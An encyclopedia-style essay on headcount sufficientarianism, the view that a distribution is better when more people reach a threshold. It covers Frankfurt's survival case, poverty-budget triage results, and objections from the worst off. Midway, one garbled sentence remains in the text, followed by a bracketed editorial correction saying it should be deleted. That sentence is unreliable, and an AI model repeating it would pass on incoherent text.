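# Headcount sufficientarianism and the favouring of people just below the line

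## The rule of maximizing how many people have enough

Headcount sufficientarianism is the ethical view that one distribution of welfare, income or other goods is better than another if more people have enough under it. Sufficientarians agree that everyone should have enough, but they disagree about what to do when some people will go short whatever anyone does, and the headcount view is one answer. Critics' main objection is that it neglects the worst off.

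### Having enough

Most theories of distributive justice compare people with each other or rank them by need. Egalitarians object when some have less than others. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Sufficientarians ask whether each person has enough, which means having reached a certain level, called the line. In the survey article *Sufficientarianism*, Shields (2020) describes this question as central to whether a society is just.

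The modern literature goes back to the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose 1987 essay "Equality as a Moral Ideal" argued that economic equality does not matter in itself. If everyone had enough, Frankfurt wrote, it "would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others". In his sense, a person has enough money if they are content with the amount they have, or could reasonably be content with it. That amount may be well above subsistence.

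Paula Casal, a critic of the view, split it into two theses in 2007, and most later writers have adopted this division. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above the line, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that certain further distributive requirements do not matter, which writers usually take to mean that once people have enough, justice places no further requirements on who gets what. Someone can hold the first without the second. Shields (2012) takes roughly this position in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, arguing that our reasons for benefiting people change once they have enough but need not disappear.

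Arguments over the negative thesis concern people who already have enough. Scarcity below the line is a matter for the positive thesis, which holds that reaching the line is important. That thesis leaves open whether to bring one person up to the line or to bring another, much further down, part of the way.

Policy debates often appeal to adequate care or schooling for all without settling whom officials should help first when money is short. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, find sufficientarian thinking in American arguments about schooling and in two-tier health systems such as Canada's, where everyone has access to basic care and those who want more buy insurance. In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), the Supreme Court let unequal school funding stand while acknowledging the importance of an "adequate" education in every district.

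Applying the rule also requires deciding where to put the line. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, distinguishes absolute lines, such as the calories a body needs to stay alive, from relative ones, such as a poverty line set with reference to median income. Timmer also points out that a vague line is often good enough. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, nobody needed an exact standard to see that a great many people lacked food and shelter. But counting the people who have enough requires a more exact line, because each person has to be placed on one side or the other, including those very close to it.

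Philosophers have said little about who should fix the line, or how. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, treat this as a problem of collective choice. They show that an odd number of people can choose the standard by simple majority without anyone gaining by voting dishonestly, if preferences are single-peaked (roughly, each voter has a favourite standard and likes the others less the further they are from it). The discussion below takes the line as given.

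### The headcount rule

Taken literally, the principle that everyone should have enough distinguishes only between outcomes in which everyone has enough and outcomes in which someone does not. It therefore ranks a society in which one person in a million falls short equally with one in which all million do. This makes it useless as a guide for anyone who cannot achieve the ideal but can get closer to it.

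The headcount rule is the most obvious refinement. Of two outcomes, the better is the one in which more people are at or above the line. Alcantud and colleagues write it as follows. Let *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ, …) list the well-being of everyone in a society, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and let α be the line, somewhere strictly between 0 and 1. Let *n*(*a*, α) be the number of people whose well-being in *a* is α or more. Then

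*a* is at least as good as *b* if and only if *n*(*a*, α) ≥ *n*(*b*, α).

If the two numbers are equal, the outcomes are equally good. If *n*(*a*, α) is larger, *a* is strictly better.

The rule ranks outcomes only by how many people have enough. Suppose there are three people, and having enough means having at least 0.5. The outcomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) and (1, 0.6, 0) rank equally because two people have enough in each. The outcome (0.9, 0.4, 0.4) ranks below both because only one person does. Raising someone from 0.1 to 0.49 doesn't change the count, but raising them from 0.49 to 0.5 adds one to it. A fall from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change the count either, since the person still has enough.

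The same rule can also apply to what people consume, such as food and clean water, instead of to their well-being. In *Haves and Have-Nots*, Chambers and Ye (2023) replace the line with a set of "sufficient" bundles and rank allocations by how many people have a bundle in the set.

A person's gap is how far they are below the line. It equals α − *a*ₜ when *a*ₜ is less than α, and 0 otherwise. The headcount rule depends only on whether each gap is zero, not on how large it is.

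Two other rules are easy to confuse with this one, because all three direct help to people who lack something. One gives priority to the worst off, so a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, whether or not it brings that person up to the line. The other aims to reduce the shortfall below the line, so partial progress counts even when nobody new reaches the line.

Frankfurt argued that when resources are scarce, they should be distributed so that as many people as possible have enough, or "to maximize the incidence of sufficiency". Dale Dorsey went further in 2008. As Timmer (2021) reads him in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, Dorsey gives the count lexical priority, meaning that no gain in any other aim can outweigh an increase in the number of people who have enough. For Dorsey, a state of affairs in which more people reach the basic minimum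 is better "no matter the arrangements below and above the minimum". But many sufficientarians, including Robert Huseby, whom Basili and colleagues cite, reject the count as a guide to policy. Basili and colleagues also observe that many authors favour giving people more priority the further they are below the line.

### Frankfurt's survival case

Frankfurt uses a case of extreme scarcity to argue for maximizing how many people have enough. Ten people each need at least five units of some resource to stay alive, and there are forty units in all.

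If the forty units are divided equally, each of the ten people gets four and everyone dies. If eight people get five units each and the other two get nothing, eight live. No division saves more, because nine people would need forty-five units. Frankfurt used the case to argue against equality, since sharing equally would be a disaster here and a morally sensible person would share unequally. The case also makes the headcount rule look attractive, because under that rule equal shares score 0 and the unequal division scores 8.

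Equal shares leave ten people one unit short each, while the unequal division leaves two people five units short each. The total shortfall is ten units either way, so someone who tried only to reduce that total would have no reason to prefer the division that keeps eight people alive.

Counting is so attractive here because the first four units are worth nothing to a person who never gets a fifth. The two people who go without would also have died on four units, so the unequal division takes nothing of value from them (setting aside any complaint about how the eight were picked). Timmer's example in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice* has the same structure. If nobody below the line will survive a grave injury, it may be best to perform as many life-saving operations as possible.

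A defender of priority to the worst off might expect Frankfurt to add that he should be fair to rival views, since the case supports the headcount rule less than it first appears to.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is garbled and should be deleted. The text continues from here.]

Frankfurt's case supports the headcount rule less than it first appears to. A utilitarian who adds up the value of lives would also save the eight. So would someone who puts the worst off first, if he measures how people fare by whether they live and not by how many units they hold, because at least two people die however the units are divided. The case is strong evidence against equal shares of a resource, but it does not show that we should follow the headcount rule when it conflicts with other views.

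With a forty-first unit, eight people still have their five, and one unit is left over. Frankfurt denies that it must go to one of the two who have nothing, though many people would feel that it must, on the principle that nobody should have more than enough while somebody has less. He argues that the unit cannot save either of them, so it need not go to them, even if the alternative is to give it to someone who already has enough. The headcount rule ranks all the options equally, because eight people survive wherever the unit goes. The same holds up to the forty-fourth unit, and the forty-fifth saves a ninth person.

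This reasoning holds only if help that leaves a person below the line is useless, which is unusual. A person on four-fifths of an adequate diet is hungry, but less hungry than a person on one-fifth, and may survive until more food arrives. Most goods for which governments and charities set minimum standards, such as income and schooling, are more like this case than like the five units.

### Deriving the rule from axioms

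Chambers and Ye derive the headcount rule differently, without appealing to survival. They impose three conditions on a complete and transitive ranking of allocations. Symmetry means that it doesn't matter which person has which bundle. Separability means that, in comparing two allocations, we can ignore anyone whose consumption is the same in both. The third condition, which is new, is sufficientarian judgment. It says that if everyone starts with the same consumption and a change to Alice's makes society worse, no subsequent change to Bob's can make society better.

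Only rankings based on how many people have a sufficient bundle satisfy all of these conditions. For the core of the proof, suppose that there were three grades of consumption, high, middle and low, and that moving one person up a grade always made society better.

1. Put Alice and Bob both at middle, along with everyone else, and drop Alice to low. Society is worse.
2. By sufficientarian judgment, moving Bob from middle to high cannot now make society better.
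3. By separability, whether Bob's move is an improvement cannot depend on where Alice stands. But we assumed that it is an improvement.

The contradiction means that there can be at most two grades, which we can call enough and not enough. The argument does not assume a line between them at the start. Symmetry makes people interchangeable, so we can compare outcomes only by how many people are in the upper grade.

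How far this supports the rule depends on the third condition, which is very demanding. It does more than put Alice first, because it gives Bob's gain no value at all while she is down. Chambers and Ye also study a weaker version, in which Bob's gain may count for something but can never fully make up for Alice's loss. For two people, that version leads to leximin, which ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is and breaks ties by the next worst off. A fairly small change in the condition therefore leads from counting how many people have enough to putting the worst off first. Alcantud and colleagues derive the headcount rule from a different set of conditions, but they say explicitly that they are not defending it and that anyone who finds one of the conditions unacceptable should reject the rule.

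### Six people below the line

In a small example, the line is 100, six people are below it, and one unit of help raises one person by one point.

| Level | Gap |
|---|---|
| 95 | 5 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 80 | 20 |
| 60 | 40 |
| 30 | 70 |
| 10 | 90 |

At the start, none of the six people has enough, and their gaps add up to 235. If the points measure welfare, every unit of help benefits its recipient, even if that person stays below 100. This was not true of Frankfurt's ten people, for whom four units were as useless as none.

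With 235 units of help, all six people reach the line, and it hardly matters which rule we follow. If we have only 35 or 100 units, at least one person will remain below the line, so we have to decide who should get the help.

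## Where a fixed budget goes when only crossings count

Economists who study poverty measurement have worked out how the headcount rule divides a limited budget. Their simplest measure is the headcount ratio, the share of the population with incomes below the poverty line. If the population's size is fixed, minimizing that share is the same as maximizing the number of people who have enough, so results about one apply to the other.

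### The budget problem

Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, ask how a policymaker should spend a budget *T* to make poverty as low as possible. The policymaker chooses how much to give each poor person, can give no more than *T* in total, and cannot take money from anyone. Bourguignon and Fields also assume that the policymaker knows everyone's income and can send any amount to any person.

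According to their Proposition 1, if the headcount measures poverty, the best policy gives the whole budget to the richest of the poor. The *n* people below the line can be ordered by their gaps, *g*₁ ≤ *g*₂ ≤ … ≤ *g*ₙ, so that person 1 is nearest the line.

1. Find the largest *k* for which *g*₁ + … + *g*ₖ is no more than *T*.
2. Give each of the first *k* people exactly their gap.
3. Give whatever remains to person *k* + 1, who stays below the line, and give nothing to anyone poorer.

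The transfers produce *k* crossings, where a crossing is a change that takes one person from below the line to the line or above. People with incomes below some cut-off receive nothing, and everyone between the cut-off and the line is raised exactly to the line. The budget and the initial distribution of income affect only where the cut-off falls.

How many people miss out depends on the budget. Subramanian (2004), in *Some Simple Analytics of Poverty Redress through Direct Income Transfers*, uses an example in which incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 20, the line is 10 and the budget is 1 per head of population. That is 40% of what it would take to bring everyone up to the line. If the cut-off is *x*, lifting everybody between *x* and 10 costs (10 − *x*)²/40 per head, which equals 1 when *x* is about 3.7. The richest 63% of the poor cross, and the poorest 37% get nothing. (Subramanian prints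 a cut-off of 8.94, which would exclude 89% of the poor, but lifting everyone above 8.94 would use less than 3% of the budget.)

### Why cheapest first is optimal

This is a version of the knapsack problem in computer science. Each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to maximise total value without exceeding a weight limit. If every item has the same value, the best method is to take the lightest first, as van Melkebeek (2025) shows in *From Dynamic Programs to Greedy Algorithms*. Here the items are people, the weights are their gaps and the limit is the budget.

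One standard proof is an exchange argument, which turns any optimal plan into the cheapest-first plan by a series of swaps.

1. Start with a plan that produces as many crossings as the budget allows. Suppose that it lifts someone with a gap of 70 and passes over someone with a gap of 40.
2. Give the money to the second person instead. One crossing replaces another, so the count stays the same, and the plan now costs 30 units less.
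3. Repeat this until nobody who misses out has a smaller gap than anybody who crosses. The plan now lifts the people with the smallest gaps, and it produces as many crossings as the plan we started with.

The second step works only because every crossing counts the same. In their lecture notes *Greedy Algorithms*, Sadagopan and Dhanalakshmi prove the equal-value case and show that the method can fail when values differ. In their example, the items have weights 1, 2, 4 and 5 and values 2, 2, 3 and 5, and the weight limit is 5. Packing the lightest items first fits only the first two, for a total value of 4, but the heaviest item alone is worth 5.

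The same thing would happen in the six-person case if a crossing by the person at 10 were worth five of anyone else's. With 100 units we would lift that person and the person at 95, for a total value of 6, rather than the four people nearest the line, for a total of 4. The headcount rule doesn't allow such weights.

### The six-person case with 80 units

| Level | Gap | Running total of gaps | Result with 80 units |
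|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 5 | Crosses |
| 90 | 10 | 15 | Crosses |
| 80 | 20 | 35 | Crosses |
| 60 | 40 | 75 | Crosses |
| 30 | 70 | 145 | No help |
| 10 | 90 | 235 | No help |

Four people can cross the line using 75 of the 80 units. Half of the budget goes to the person at 60, while the people at 30 and 10 get nothing. The budget can't lift any other group of four over the line, because even the smallest change, replacing the person at 60 with the person at 30, would take 105 units. The 80 units could instead bring the people at 30 and 10 up to 60 each, but nobody would cross, so the headcount rule would rank this outcome equal to giving no help.

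Triage toward the line means first helping the people who are cheapest to lift across it, who are often those nearest to it.

Five units are left over. Bourguignon and Fields's formula gives them to the person at 30, who ends up at 35, but the count would be the same if the allocator kept them. Subramanian (2004), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy with an Egalitarian Constraint*, assumes that money which cannot reduce measured poverty will go to some other purpose, such as infrastructure. In an example there, three people have incomes of 10, 30 and 40, the line is 50 and the budget is 40. Raising the two richest to the line takes 30, and the other 10 does not go to the poorest person, whose income stays at 10.

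No plan produces more crossings than lifting the people closest to the line first, but other plans sometimes produce as many. With 105 units in the six-person case, the allocator can still lift only four people, but the fourth could now be the person at 30 instead of the person at 60. The headcount rule ranks these two outcomes equally, so an allocator who wanted to help worse-off people could do so here without losing a crossing. With 145 units, both can cross, so the allocator no longer has to choose between them.

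### When there is enough for everyone

Proposition 1 creates a conflict only if the budget is smaller than the sum of the gaps, which is 235 units in the six-person case.

Even if there is eventually enough money for everyone to cross, the worst off may be helped last. Suppose that 80 units arrive each year, that people keep what they gain and that the allocator can save leftover units. In the first year the people at 95, 90, 80 and 60 cross. In the second year the allocator has 85 units and uses 70 to bring the person at 30 across. The person at 10 gets no help until the third year, when the allocator has 95 units. No other order would produce a higher count in any of the three years.

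In practice, bringing everyone up to the line costs much more than the sum of the gaps. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) puts the sum of all gaps below $2.15 a day at 0.08% of world GDP in 2023. That would be the annual cost if governments knew exactly how poor each household was, but they usually have to judge from things officials can check, such as what a house is made of. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that, with this kind of information, cutting the poverty rate to 1% in 23 countries would cost $170 billion a year, or 5.5 times the resulting reduction in gaps.

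Poor information also makes it harder to tell who is nearest the line, but it does not necessarily stop triage toward the line. Suppose officials can see only which group a household belongs to. To minimize the poverty rate, they should adjust the transfers until a little more money would lift the same number of people over the line in every group that gets a partial transfer. The best allocation therefore depends on how many people in each group are just short of the line after the transfer, not on how poor the group is.

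Sahoo and colleagues prove that for some populations this policy fails a test they call weak equity. The test requires that no group loses when the budget grows, and that worse-off groups get at least as much of any extra money as better-off ones. The policy passes for other populations, such as those where the groups' income distributions differ only by a shift up or down and, within each group, the number of people at each income rises toward the line.

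### When crossings cost different amounts

In the six-person case, raising anyone by one point costs one unit, so the person nearest the line is also the cheapest to lift over it. If costs differ, the headcount rule gives priority to the people who cost least to lift, even if others are nearer the line. Suppose the person at 10 has cataracts, and an operation costing three units would bring them to 100. They would then come before the person at 95, whose crossing costs five. The exchange argument still applies, with costs in place of gaps.

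The rule neglects people who are expensive to lift over the line, whether or not they are the worst off. They often are, since large gaps usually cost more to close, but there are exceptions.

A public employment scheme need not favour people just below the line. In his review of transfers and wage programmes, Subramanian considers a scheme whose wage equals the poverty line and replaces whatever the worker earned before. Each place costs the same whether the worker used to earn 1 or 9. With a line of 10 and a budget of 1 per head, the scheme has places for 20% of the poor. The headcount is the same whichever 20% they are, so officials could give all the places to the poorest people without reducing the number who cross the line.

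The headcount rule affects how high the wage should be. Critics of the Employment Guarantee Scheme in the Indian state of Maharashtra found in 1980 that 90% of the people working on it were still below the poverty line, and concluded that it should pay more. The economist Kaushik Basu, whom Subramanian quotes, replied that lower wages allow a scheme to employ more people needy enough to accept them. Someone who wanted to minimize the headcount with a fixed stock of grain, Basu wrote, "would try to heap it on people" so that as many as possible crossed the line. Basu thought that most of us would rather spread the grain over the poorest, even if nobody crossed.

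### When the allocator may also take

Bourguignon and Fields do not allow negative transfers. They point out that without this restriction, the policymaker could reduce the headcount further by moving money from the poorest people to the richest of those still below the line.

Suppose the allocator has 30 units in the six-person case. Lifting the people at 95 and 90 across the line uses 15 units, and the remaining 15 are too few for the person at 80, who needs 20. The count therefore stops at two unless the allocator may also take units from people. In that case, the allocator can raise the count to three by moving five units from the person at 10, who falls to 5, to the person at 80. This is an upward transfer, a benefit to a better-off person below the line at the expense of someone worse off. The five units could equally have come from the person at 30 or the person at 60, because the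 headcount rule does not distinguish between people who stay below the line.

An allocator who can freely take from some people to give to others hardly needs a budget. If each unit taken from one person buys a unit for another, and nobody can fall below zero, the people at 30 and 10 can supply 40 units between them. With no outside help, the allocator could take 35 of these units and lift the people at 95, 90 and 80 to the line. With a budget of 35, the allocator could take all 40 and lift the person at 60 as well, leaving four people with enough and two with nothing.

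Hoddinott and Quisumbing (2003), in *Methods for Microeconometric Risk and Vulnerability Assessments*, give an example with two households that are both certain to be poor next year. Moving enough consumption from one to the other to lift the recipient above the poverty line reduces the headcount but makes the other household even poorer.

The headcount rule does not forbid this. In the paper on egalitarian constraints, Subramanian describes the ban on taxing the poor as a value judgement that the policymaker adds to the objective, and considers adding others. One is that the poorer of two people must never get less help than the other. If we impose this in the six-person case with 80 units, we can give 5 to the person at 95 and 10 to each of the other five. Everyone gets something, but only two people cross instead of four, and no plan that satisfies the constraint can lift a third person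 over the line.

Lifting the poorest person first and working upward does not always minimize the headcount under this constraint, although Subramanian concludes that it does. With 100 units in the six-person case, this method would lift only the person at 10. Giving 5 units to the person at 95, 10 to the person at 90 and 20 to each of the others satisfies the constraint, uses 95 units and lifts three people.

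### When outcomes are uncertain

So far the allocator has known what each unit would achieve. The headcount rule, as stated, compares only outcomes that are certain, but a natural extension is to maximize the expected number of people who have enough. Each person then adds their probability of reaching the line to the total.

Suppose the budget is too small to lift the person at 30 above the line, but we can replace their situation with a gamble that has a 10% chance of 100 and a 90% chance of 0. Leaving them at 30 adds nothing to the expected count, while the gamble adds 0.1, so the extended rule favours the gamble, even though it reduces their expected level from 30 to 10. The rule would still favour the gamble if the chance of crossing were one in a million.

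Hoddinott and Quisumbing discuss a similar problem with a measure of vulnerability, defined as the probability that a household will be poor in the future. A household that is certain to end up just below the line has a measured vulnerability of 1. If we give it an even chance of ending up slightly above the line or slightly further below, with the same average, its measured vulnerability falls to 0.5, but it is worse off if it dislikes risk. They write that a policymaker who wanted to reduce vulnerability by this measure "should introduce new risks or remove insurance".

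The extended rule is extremely cautious for people who already have enough. Under it, a person at 100 should refuse a gamble with a 99% chance of 200 and a 1% chance of 99, because only the fall to 99 would change the count.

The allocator can also gamble the five units left over from the budget of 80. In a fair lottery, five units give a 1-in-14 chance of winning the 70 that the person at 30 needs, or a 1-in-18 chance of winning the 90 that the person at 10 needs. The first adds more to the expected count, so the person closer to the line again takes priority.

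But in some cases uncertainty also directs help to people with less. In *Subsidy Allocations in the Presence of Income Shocks*, Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg (2020) model families that face unexpected expenses, and ask how to divide a budget to minimize the expected number that ever run out of money. Take a family with no savings, whose income after regular expenses is *c* a month and whose unexpected expenses average *s* a month, where *s* is less than *c*. Its probability of ever running out of money is *s*/*c*. A small increase in income reduces this probability at a rate of *s*/*c*², the probability divided by income, and families with the highest rate should get help first.

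The resulting order depends on both income and risk. A family with an income of 10 and unexpected expenses averaging 9 has a 90% probability of ruin, while one with an income of 4 and expenses averaging 2 has a 50% probability. An extra unit of income would reduce the first family's risk to about 82% and the second's to 40%, so the second gets priority although it is in less danger. If two families have the same probability of ruin, the one with the lower income gets priority. In this model even the first unit of help reduces the expected number of ruined families, whereas in the six-person case the first 89 units given to the person at 10 would leave the count unchanged.

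## The objection from the worst off and the replies to it

In the six-person case, an allocator with 80 units who follows the headcount rule lifts four people over the line and gives little or nothing to the people at 30 and 10. Most philosophers of distributive justice reject the rule because of cases like this. Critics call this the upward transfers objection. Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, calls it the inverted priority objection, because the rule reverses the usual concern for the worse off.

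### Small gains against large ones

Shields gave a simple version of the objection in 2012. The line is 100 units, the level of someone who is very well off, and a person with 1 unit is extremely badly off. We can give one unit to a person at 99 or 98 units to a person at 1, so the possible outcomes are (100, 1) and (99, 99). The headcount rule favours (100, 1), because one person has enough there and nobody does in (99, 99). Shields thinks this is wrong. The 98 units would take one person from misery to just short of being very well off, and the only drawback is that the other person would stay at that same level.

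Richard Arneson's version from 2002, which Zameska (2020) quotes, involves far more people. Millions are living lives of "hellish quality", perhaps as bad as those of concentration camp victims. We can raise them to a moderate quality of life close to the line, but we can't get any of them across it. Or we can make one person just below the line slightly better off, so that she reaches it. The headcount rule favours helping her, and would still do so if billions of people were living hellish lives.

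The economist John Roemer, whom Knight quotes, complained in 2004 that the doctrine accepts "extremely large trade-offs" of a worse-off person's welfare for a small gain to someone better off. The rule sets no limit on these trade-offs, because it gives no weight to anything that happens to a person who will be below the line whatever we do.

### Two conditions on transfers

Economists often express concern for the worse off as a condition on how a ranking should treat transfers. Two of these conditions are standard.

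The Pigou–Dalton condition favours transferring some amount from a better-off person to a worse-off person, provided that the recipient does not end up ahead of the giver and nobody else's level changes. If the better-off person starts at *a*ᵢ, the worse-off person at *a*ⱼ and the amount is δ, then *a*ᵢ − δ must be at least *a*ⱼ + δ.

Hammond equity drops the requirement that the two amounts be equal. It favours any change that brings two people closer together and leaves the same person ahead, even if the better-off person loses 50 units and the worse-off person gains only 1.

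Alcantud and colleagues show with one example that the headcount rule violates both. The line is 1/2.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome *a* | 5/8 | 0 | 1 |
| Outcome *b* | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1 |

From *a* to *b*, person 1 loses 1/4 and person 2 gains 1/4. Person 1 is still better off than person 2, so both conditions favour *b*. But person 1 falls below the line, so the headcount rule ranks *a* strictly higher. If we start from *b* instead, the rule favours taking everything person 2 has to lift person 1 over the line.

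Violating Hammond equity would not be very damaging by itself. Utilitarians violate it too, since they would not let one person lose 50 units of welfare so that another could gain 1. The Pigou–Dalton condition is harder to dismiss, because the transfers it favours leave total welfare unchanged. Utilitarians are indifferent to such transfers, while egalitarians and prioritarians welcome them. The headcount rule, unlike all three views, ranks the transfer in this example as a change for the worse.

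If everyone is exactly at the line, the rule forbids pushing one person below it, however much everyone else would gain. Alcantud and colleagues use a condition of this kind to derive the rule. But the rule gives no such protection to someone who is already below the line.

### Whether help short of the line is worthless

Frankfurt anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that people below a threshold do not necessarily benefit from resources that bring them closer to it, and that "what is crucial for them is to attain the threshold". If help that leaves someone below the threshold does nothing for them, withholding it does them no harm.

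This is true of his survival case, of half a bridge, and of a drug that works only if the patient completes the course. Frankfurt extends the point to money with the example of someone saving for an expensive purchase. The last dollar, which makes the purchase possible, may bring more satisfaction than any dollar before it. But this doesn't make the earlier dollars worthless, because the saver could have spent them on something else.

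The reply also fails if the line is a level of welfare, because moving closer to it then means being better off. In Arneson's case, the quality of life of the people in hell would improve hugely, even though none of them would reach the line.

Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt’s “Doctrine of Sufficiency” Sufficient?*, argues that the reply doesn't work for Frankfurt's own line either. By Frankfurt's standard of contentment, someone who can barely get by does not have enough, so the five units that keep a person alive in the survival case may leave them well below the line.

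Chung modifies the case. There are still ten people and 40 units, and everyone still needs five units to survive. To be content, they need 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units respectively. We can make at most six people content, because the six smallest amounts add up to exactly 40. The other four die. Keeping the six alive would have taken only 30 units, and the remaining ten would have saved two more people. Maximizing the number of people who have enough, in Frankfurt's sense, lets those two die so that the six can be content as well as alive.

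Chung takes another counterexample, about pain, from an exchange between Frankfurt and the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family has one healthy, happy child and one child with a painful disability. If they move to the city, the disabled child will get better treatment and schooling and be less miserable, though still not happy. The healthy child will find life there disagreeable. If they move to the suburbs, the healthy child will flourish, but the disabled child won't get the better treatment and schooling. Nagel thinks that equality favours the city. Frankfurt agrees that the disabled child's needs are more urgent, but says this is because the child doesn't have enough, not because the child has less than someone else.

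Chung points out that counting the children who are content favours the suburbs, where one child is content, over the city, where neither is. Even if the healthy child would still be content in the city, the count would be one in both places, and the rule would give the family no reason to choose the city. Frankfurt's judgement about the urgency of the disabled child's needs is plausible, but it can't be derived from a rule that gives no weight to improvements that leave people below the line.

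Frankfurt's view could be repaired by having two lines, one for survival and one for contentment, and putting survival first. Huseby has defended a view of this kind, and it would save eight people in Chung's modified case. Chung objects that it can waste resources. Suppose one person needs five units to survive and has none, another already has the seven needed for contentment, and one more unit becomes available. Huseby gives people below the upper line absolute priority over people above it, so the unit goes to the first person, who dies anyway. This objection is weaker than the others, because a view about welfare has no reason to give the dying person the unit if it does nothing for them. The waste occurs only if we count units of the resource as benefits in themselves.

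Frankfurt could also add a proviso that forbids letting more people die than necessary. But as Chung says, an egalitarian could add the same proviso and would then also save the eight. Chung concludes that the doctrine of sufficiency has to give some priority to people who are worse off, which is the kind of commitment Frankfurt wanted to avoid.

### What triage supports

Emergency medicine looks like the best practical case for counting, though in normal times doctors often treat the sickest first. When there are too few ventilators, doctors try to save as many lives as they can, and they may pass over the sickest patients to do so. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, cite New York State's 2015 guidelines for an influenza pandemic. The primary goal of these guidelines is "to save the most lives".

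Echenique and colleagues propose a measure of welfare that makes this shift. In its simplest version, *m* is the average probability of survival, *w* is the probability for the worst-off patient, and welfare *v* is the number for which

*v* = (1 − *v*)*m* + *vw*, or equivalently *v* = *m*/(1 + *m* − *w*).

When *v* is low, nearly all the weight is on the average. As *v* rises, more of it moves to the worst-off patient. The same *v* appears on both sides because the level of welfare and the weights determine each other.

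In their numerical example, a ventilator doubles a patient's chance of survival, from 10% to 20% for a vulnerable patient and from 50% to 100% for a stronger one. Suppose that 18% of patients are vulnerable. If there are ventilators for 60% of all patients, *v* is higher when the vulnerable get them first, but if there are ventilators for only 40%, it is higher when the stronger patients do. If there are too few for all the vulnerable patients, at least one of them will have a 10% chance whatever the doctors do, so treating the stronger patients first is always better by this measure.

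If the line is survival, the expected number of people who reach it is the average probability of survival multiplied by the number of patients. The headcount rule would therefore put the stronger patients first at every level of scarcity. The rule agrees with this measure in a crisis but not in the first situation above, where there are ventilators for 60% of patients.

Even in a crisis, triage does not support the headcount rule's recommendation in Shields's example. Stronger patients have priority because a ventilator raises their chance of survival by 50 percentage points and a vulnerable patient's by only 10. In Shields's example, the person near the line would gain one unit and the person at 1 would gain 98, so a doctor who wanted to do the most good would help the person at 1.

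Scarcity does not always count against the worst off. Echenique and colleagues also study measures that give the worst off more weight as welfare falls. They suggest applying these to vaccination, because the most vulnerable may have the strongest claim to a vaccine early in a pandemic, when few people are immune. They describe governments that responded to crises by moving education spending toward programmes for vulnerable students.

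### Keeping lexical priority for crossings

Zameska accepts that the headcount rule has serious faults but wants to keep its central idea. On what Zameska calls revised lexical sufficientarianism, we compare two outcomes in three steps:

1. The better outcome is the one with fewer people below the line.
2. If these numbers are equal, it is the one with the smaller total shortfall, which is the sum of everyone's gaps.
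3. If the shortfalls are also equal, it is the one with more total welfare above the line.

This makes Zameska's view sensitive to how badly off people are. If the line is 10, the headcount rule ranks (−10, −10) and (−100, −1000) equally because nobody has enough in either. Zameska's view ranks the first higher because its total shortfall is 40, compared with 1,120 in the second.

The change makes little difference to the six-person case with 80 units. Four people still cross, but the five units left over must now go to the person at 30 or the person at 10. The view doesn't favour either of them, since the total shortfall falls by five either way. Zameska allows a variant that gives more weight to deeper shortfalls, which would give the five units to the person at 10. Step 2 matters more when the budget is too small for anyone to cross. With four units, for example, it would determine where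 the whole budget goes. But in Shields's and Arneson's examples a crossing is possible, so the view gives the same answers as the headcount rule.

Zameska concedes that the answer in Arneson's case is deeply counterintuitive, but defends lexical priority by pointing to an equally bad result for its rivals. In an example from the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji, 100,000 young people have a deadly disease. One medicine would let one of them live a normal life, while the rest die in two days. For the same money, another medicine would give all 100,000 one very pleasant day, and the total benefit would be greater. A view that adds up benefits, even one that gives extra weight to the worse off, may require choosing the pleasant day. With enough patients, it would require choosing a pleasant minute. Lexical priority for crossings rules this out. Zameska argues that every theory has some counterintuitive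 results, so we should choose the one with the fewest.

But lexical priority for crossings doesn't explain why the cure seems better. Suppose the cured patient would live to old age with a chronic condition that keeps them slightly below the line. Most people who favoured the cure before would surely still favour it. Zameska's view no longer implies that the cure is better, because the cure doesn't take the patient across the line, and giving everyone a pleasant day reduces the total shortfall by more.

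A better explanation is that the cure gives one person a very large benefit, while the pleasant day gives each person a small one. Zameska mentions Larry Temkin and Caspar Hare, who share the intuition and defend roughly this kind of principle without being sufficientarians. Such a principle favours the cure. It also favours the people in hell in Arneson's case, since each of them would gain far more than the person near the line. We can therefore reject the pleasant day without accepting upward transfers.

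One can also defend adding up small benefits. Knight imagines an airport that could replace a shabby terminal used by ten million passengers a year. A new terminal would make their journeys a little more pleasant, but a handful of construction workers would probably be seriously injured building it. Knight thinks it is permissible to build it. If that is right, many small benefits can sometimes outweigh a few grave harms, and Benbaji's case is a weaker argument for lexical priority than it seems.

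Zameska's other main argument is that lexical priority avoids the "repugnant conclusion" that a world of extremely happy people can be worse than a much larger one whose inhabitants have lives barely worth living. Tännsjö (2021), in *Setting Health-Care Priorities*, responds that lexical priority leads to a worse conclusion. Its first step favours having fewer people below the line, so it ranks a world in which a few people suffer terribly above one in which a huge number are quite happy but fall slightly short of the line.

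Tännsjö also doubts that the view would have good effects on health care. Zameska expected it to support moving money from slightly extending the lives of the elderly to treating mental illness. But treatment could probably give many people with mental illness a life worth living without bringing them up to the line, while many patients with slight discomforts could easily cross it. Lexical priority would direct the money to the second group. The higher the line, the more people with serious illnesses would lose out.

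### Excessive priority

Many sufficientarians avoid upward transfers by changing what has lexical priority. They aim first to provide enough "or as close to enough as is possible", in Knight's phrase. Huseby and the philosopher Roger Crisp take this to mean that among people below the line, those furthest below it have the strongest claims, so in Shields's example they would help the person at 1.

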